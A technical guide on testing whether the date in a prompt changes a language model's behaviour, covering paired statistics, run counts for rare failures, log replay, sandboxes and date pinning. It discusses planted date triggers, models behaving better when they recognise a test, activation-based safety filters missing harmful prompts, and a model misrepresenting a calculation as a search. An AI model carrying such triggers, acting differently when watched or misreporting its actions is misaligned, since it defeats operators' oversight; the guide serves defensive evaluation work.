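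Large changes in a model's output probabilities are a poor guide to which dates cause ordinary errors. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test that Zahran and colleagues examined, the six dates with the largest changes were no more harmful on average than random ones. Testing only the dates with the largest changes would save an operator work, since measuring the changes doesn't require new answers. This approach might work better for finding a planted trigger with a strong effect, but only if the prompts include the kind of task that the trigger affects.

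Some tasks have different correct answers on different dates. If a customer asks whether a purchase is still within a 30-day return period, a model that gives the same answer on every date must be wrong on some of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked that none of their test questions had answers that changed with the date, but real requests sometimes do. The operator has to write an expected answer for each date or score these tasks separately.

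### What to count

An operator needs both churn and net shift, but neither shows what kind of errors the date causes.

Operators should count refusals separately because an ordinary test scores them as wrong answers. Under one date in 1963, 18 of Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU answers went from right to wrong, and 11 of those replies contained no answer letter. The refusal count can also be wrong, as when XSTest's search for phrases such as "I can't" missed every refusal by gpt-oss until Zahran and colleagues converted the model's curly apostrophes to straight ones. Operators should also keep a separate count of replies that never reach a final answer.

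An operator who uses a filter that reads the model's internal activations should include that filter in the sweep. Zahran and colleagues set such filters for Llama 3.2 3B to flag 1% of harmless prompts under one date. At the same threshold, one type of filter missed 2.4% of harmful prompts with that date and 3.7–4.4% with some dates in December and January. With a date in 1963, it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

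For an agent, the operator should compare which tools it calls, the order of the calls and the values it passes to each tool, because two runs can end with the same answer even though one of them deleted a file. The operator should also count payments, deletions and messages to outsiders separately from minor errors. In a combined count, one extra deletion of a customer's records and one fewer spelling mistake would cancel out. Neither date study measured tool calls or irreversible actions, so this advice is an inference from how agents work.

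If a language model grades the results, the date it receives must also stay fixed. A grader on OpenAI's API may receive the actual date even if the tested model is given a different one.

### McNemar's test for paired results

Suppose an operator runs 200 tasks with today's date and the same 200 with tomorrow's:

| | Correct with tomorrow's date | Wrong with tomorrow's date |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with today's date** | 148 | 12 |
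| **Wrong with today's date** | 3 | 37 |

The number of correct answers falls from 160 to 151. Churn is 7.5%, and the net shift is −4.5 points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 185 tasks with unchanged results. If the date didn't affect the error rate, each of the other 15 would be equally likely to switch in either direction. Let a be the number that go from right to wrong and b the number that go from wrong to right. For unequal a and b, the p-value is

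p = 2 × Σⱼ C(a + b, j) / 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ

where j runs from 0 to the smaller of a and b, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If a and b are equal, p is 1. In the example, the sum of the C terms is 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576, so p = 2 × 576/32,768 = 0.035. A split this uneven would occur by chance in 3.5% of such tests.

A comparison that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.28 and miss the effect.

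A p-value of 0.035 is reasonable evidence if the operator tested only one date. With 30 dates, there is up to a 79% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 even if none has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, so the example is no longer significant. For a result based on 15 switches to be significant, at least 14 would have to go the same way if the operator tested 30 dates, and all 15 if the operator tested 365.

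Zahran and colleagues used this correction for their scores and Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict, for refusals. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Of the study's 192 comparisons between a baseline and a random plausible date, two had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and one of those was an improvement. Neither remained significant after correction.

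The number of prompts determines how small a shift the test can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real shift, the operator needs roughly

n = (z + 0.84)² × churn / shift²

prompts, where z is 1.96 for a single date and 3.14 for 30 dates with the Bonferroni correction. With 6.6% churn and a shift of one point, this gives about 5,200 prompts for one date. With 30 dates, it gives about 10,500 prompts, which the operator has to run under every date.

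### Checking a bad date on new prompts

When an operator tests many dates, the one with the worst result usually looks worse than it is, because chance helped make it the worst. To correct for this, the operator can run a split-half check, which means picking the worst date using half of the prompts and measuring its effect on the other half.

An operator might test 30 dates on 2,000 prompts and find 6.6% churn. Even if no date had a real effect, the date that did worst on the first 1,000 prompts would typically appear to lower the score on them by more than a point. Its expected loss on the other 1,000 would be zero. A real loss of three points should appear in both halves.

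A date that lowers a model's score on the prompts used to choose it may not lower the score on other prompts. Zahran and colleagues searched for harmful dates in 24 combinations of model and test, and in 14 they found a date that lowered the score on the 32 prompts used to choose it. In five of those 14, the model scored slightly higher than at baseline on the 96 test prompts. The large drops in Llama scores persisted on the test prompts.

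Similar prompts should stay in the same half. If a log contains 50 versions of one customer's question, a random split puts some in each half, and an error specific to that question looks like a general effect. The check also can't show what happens with types of request missing from both halves.

### The cost of searching for rare failures

An agent that makes an unauthorized payment once in 10,000 sessions would hardly affect an average score. To find such a failure, the operator needs many more runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

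n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After that many clean runs, the operator can exclude a failure rate above p with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs per date | Clean runs for 365 dates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,585 |
| 1% | 299 | 109,135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10.9 million |

An operator needs about 30,000 runs without the behaviour for each date to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence for that date, or about 11 million runs for a year. For 95% confidence about all 365 dates together, the operator needs about 89,000 such runs per date, or 32 million in total.

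These figures assume that no run fails. If one does, the operator needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to exclude the same rate. The figures also assume that the grader catches every failure. A grader that catches only half of them doubles the number of runs needed. The requests have to represent real use. Repeating one prompt 30,000 times with greedy decoding counts as only one run.

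If the failure already occurs on ordinary dates, the operator needs to test whether it is more common on a particular date. With a separate sample for each date, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 runs requires about 235,000 runs per date.

Strong triggers take far fewer runs to find than rare failures. A date that makes 10% of ordinary requests fail would probably cause a failure within 29 runs. An operator could therefore give every date in the next year 300 runs and save the 30,000 runs for dates about to arrive. This division is an inference from the table, not a published standard.

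OpenAI used a stricter requirement when it searched real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehavior after releasing GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* assumes that an audit reliably finds a new kind of failure only if it occurs at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies, the search could reliably find only failures that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies or so. Sampling that many replies for every date in a year would take about 256 million replies.

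### Trying tomorrow's date early

An operator can get realistic requests from its own logs. OpenAI removes identifying information from recent conversations and then replays them with a new model, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

An operator could use the same method to test a new date by keeping the model the same and replaying each request twice, once with today's date and once with tomorrow's. OpenAI does not propose this, so its usefulness for dates is an inference.

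Comparing replays under two dates could avoid one of the method's main errors. OpenAI predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The actual figure was 35.2, mostly because the replay set-up differed from the real product. Both replays in the comparison have the same set-up, so much of this error should cancel, unless the set-up prevents a failure under both dates.

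Comparing real sessions on consecutive days is less reliable. OpenAI found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next. Changes in users' requests and system prompts could explain some of this variation, and could just as easily be mistaken for a date effect.

Tests of agents need simulated tools, because a replay that sends an email or deletes a file does real damage. In OpenAI's tests, a second language model simulated the tool results, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. A third model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the third model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the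 time. For a date test, the simulated clock and file times would also have to match the test date, or the agent would notice a conflict that doesn't occur in normal use.

Outsiders can use public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used WildChat and 1.75 when it used recent private data. WildChat's age is a further drawback for date tests, since people in those conversations may refer to events of 2023 as recent.

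As a last check, the operator can copy a small share of users' requests into a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's actions have no outside effect, and run them there with tomorrow's date. Using tomorrow's date in the users' live sessions would produce wrong answers about today. On a service with a million sessions a day, copying 1% gives 10,000 runs. If none fails, the operator can exclude a failure rate above about 1 in 3,300.

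The test has to finish before the first user gets the new date. The deadline is 00:00 UTC if everyone receives the UTC date, but 10:00 UTC the day before if users receive their local date. The alarm threshold also has to be strict, since a daily test at the 5% level could raise about 18 false alarms a year. None of these sources describes releasing a date early, so this too is an inference, based on how companies release software in stages.

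### Failures that a date sweep can miss

If a provider inserts the date on its own servers, a developer can't replace it with tomorrow's date for an early test or pin it to a past date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a case where someone wanted to pin a past date.

A partial substitute is to run the same prompts at 23:30 and 00:30 UTC, so that the API's date changes between the two runs. A second pair of runs at 11:30 and 12:30 shows how much results change in an hour without a new date. Comparing the two pairs over several weeks would separate most date effects from other server changes. Neither date study tried this method, which can detect a harmful date only after that date arrives.

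A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in normal use. Realistic replays reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests. A replay with tomorrow's date would probably remain hard to recognize as a test, but a conversation about this week's news with a date two years ahead would be easier.

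A planted trigger may also require more than a date. If it requires a certain date and a feature that occurs in 1 of 1,000 requests, it can affect at most 0.1% of that day's sessions, and the operator needs about 3,000 representative runs to find it. If the feature occurs in one of a million requests, the operator needs about three million runs. If the trigger requires a secret phrase, replaying ordinary logs will never activate it.

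A trigger may also depend on how the date is written, so the sweep should give the date in the same format and position as the real product does.

### Removing, pinning or coarsening the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fixing it and reporting it. This is good advice for benchmarks, whose questions rarely depend on today's date. In a product, every way of making the date more stable also makes some answers worse:

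| Date in the prompt | Different strings in a year | Effect on answers about today |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 365 | Usually correct, apart from time-zone errors |
| Month and year | 12 | The model doesn't know the day or weekday |
| Pinned date | 1 | Wrong on almost every day |
| No date | 0 | The model assumes a year from its training, often an old one |

Testing takes far fewer runs if the prompt gives only the month and year, as Claude Code does in some tool descriptions. At 30,000 runs per string, the twelve strings for a year take 360,000 runs, compared with 11 million for a year of full dates. But if one of the twelve strings is harmful, sessions can receive it for a whole month. Omitting the day may also do little to reduce date-dependence in the Llama models, whose output depends largely on the month.

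For a general assistant, the full date is usually worth keeping. Suppose 2% of requests depend on today's date and the model gets half of them wrong without it. Removing the date would then add 10,000 wrong answers per million requests, but no plausible date caused a statistically significant loss in Zahran and colleagues' tests. A program that only sorts support tickets by topic gains little from the date, so the operator can leave it out.

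A system with two models can use both approaches. If an agent needs the current date to schedule payments, the model that reviews its irreversible actions could have a pinned date or none. A trigger for 1 January 2028 would be less likely to affect both models at midnight, even if they were copies of the same model. The agent's payment instructions might still reveal the date to the reviewer. Without today's date, the reviewer could not check whether a payment was late, but an ordinary program could check the due dates instead.
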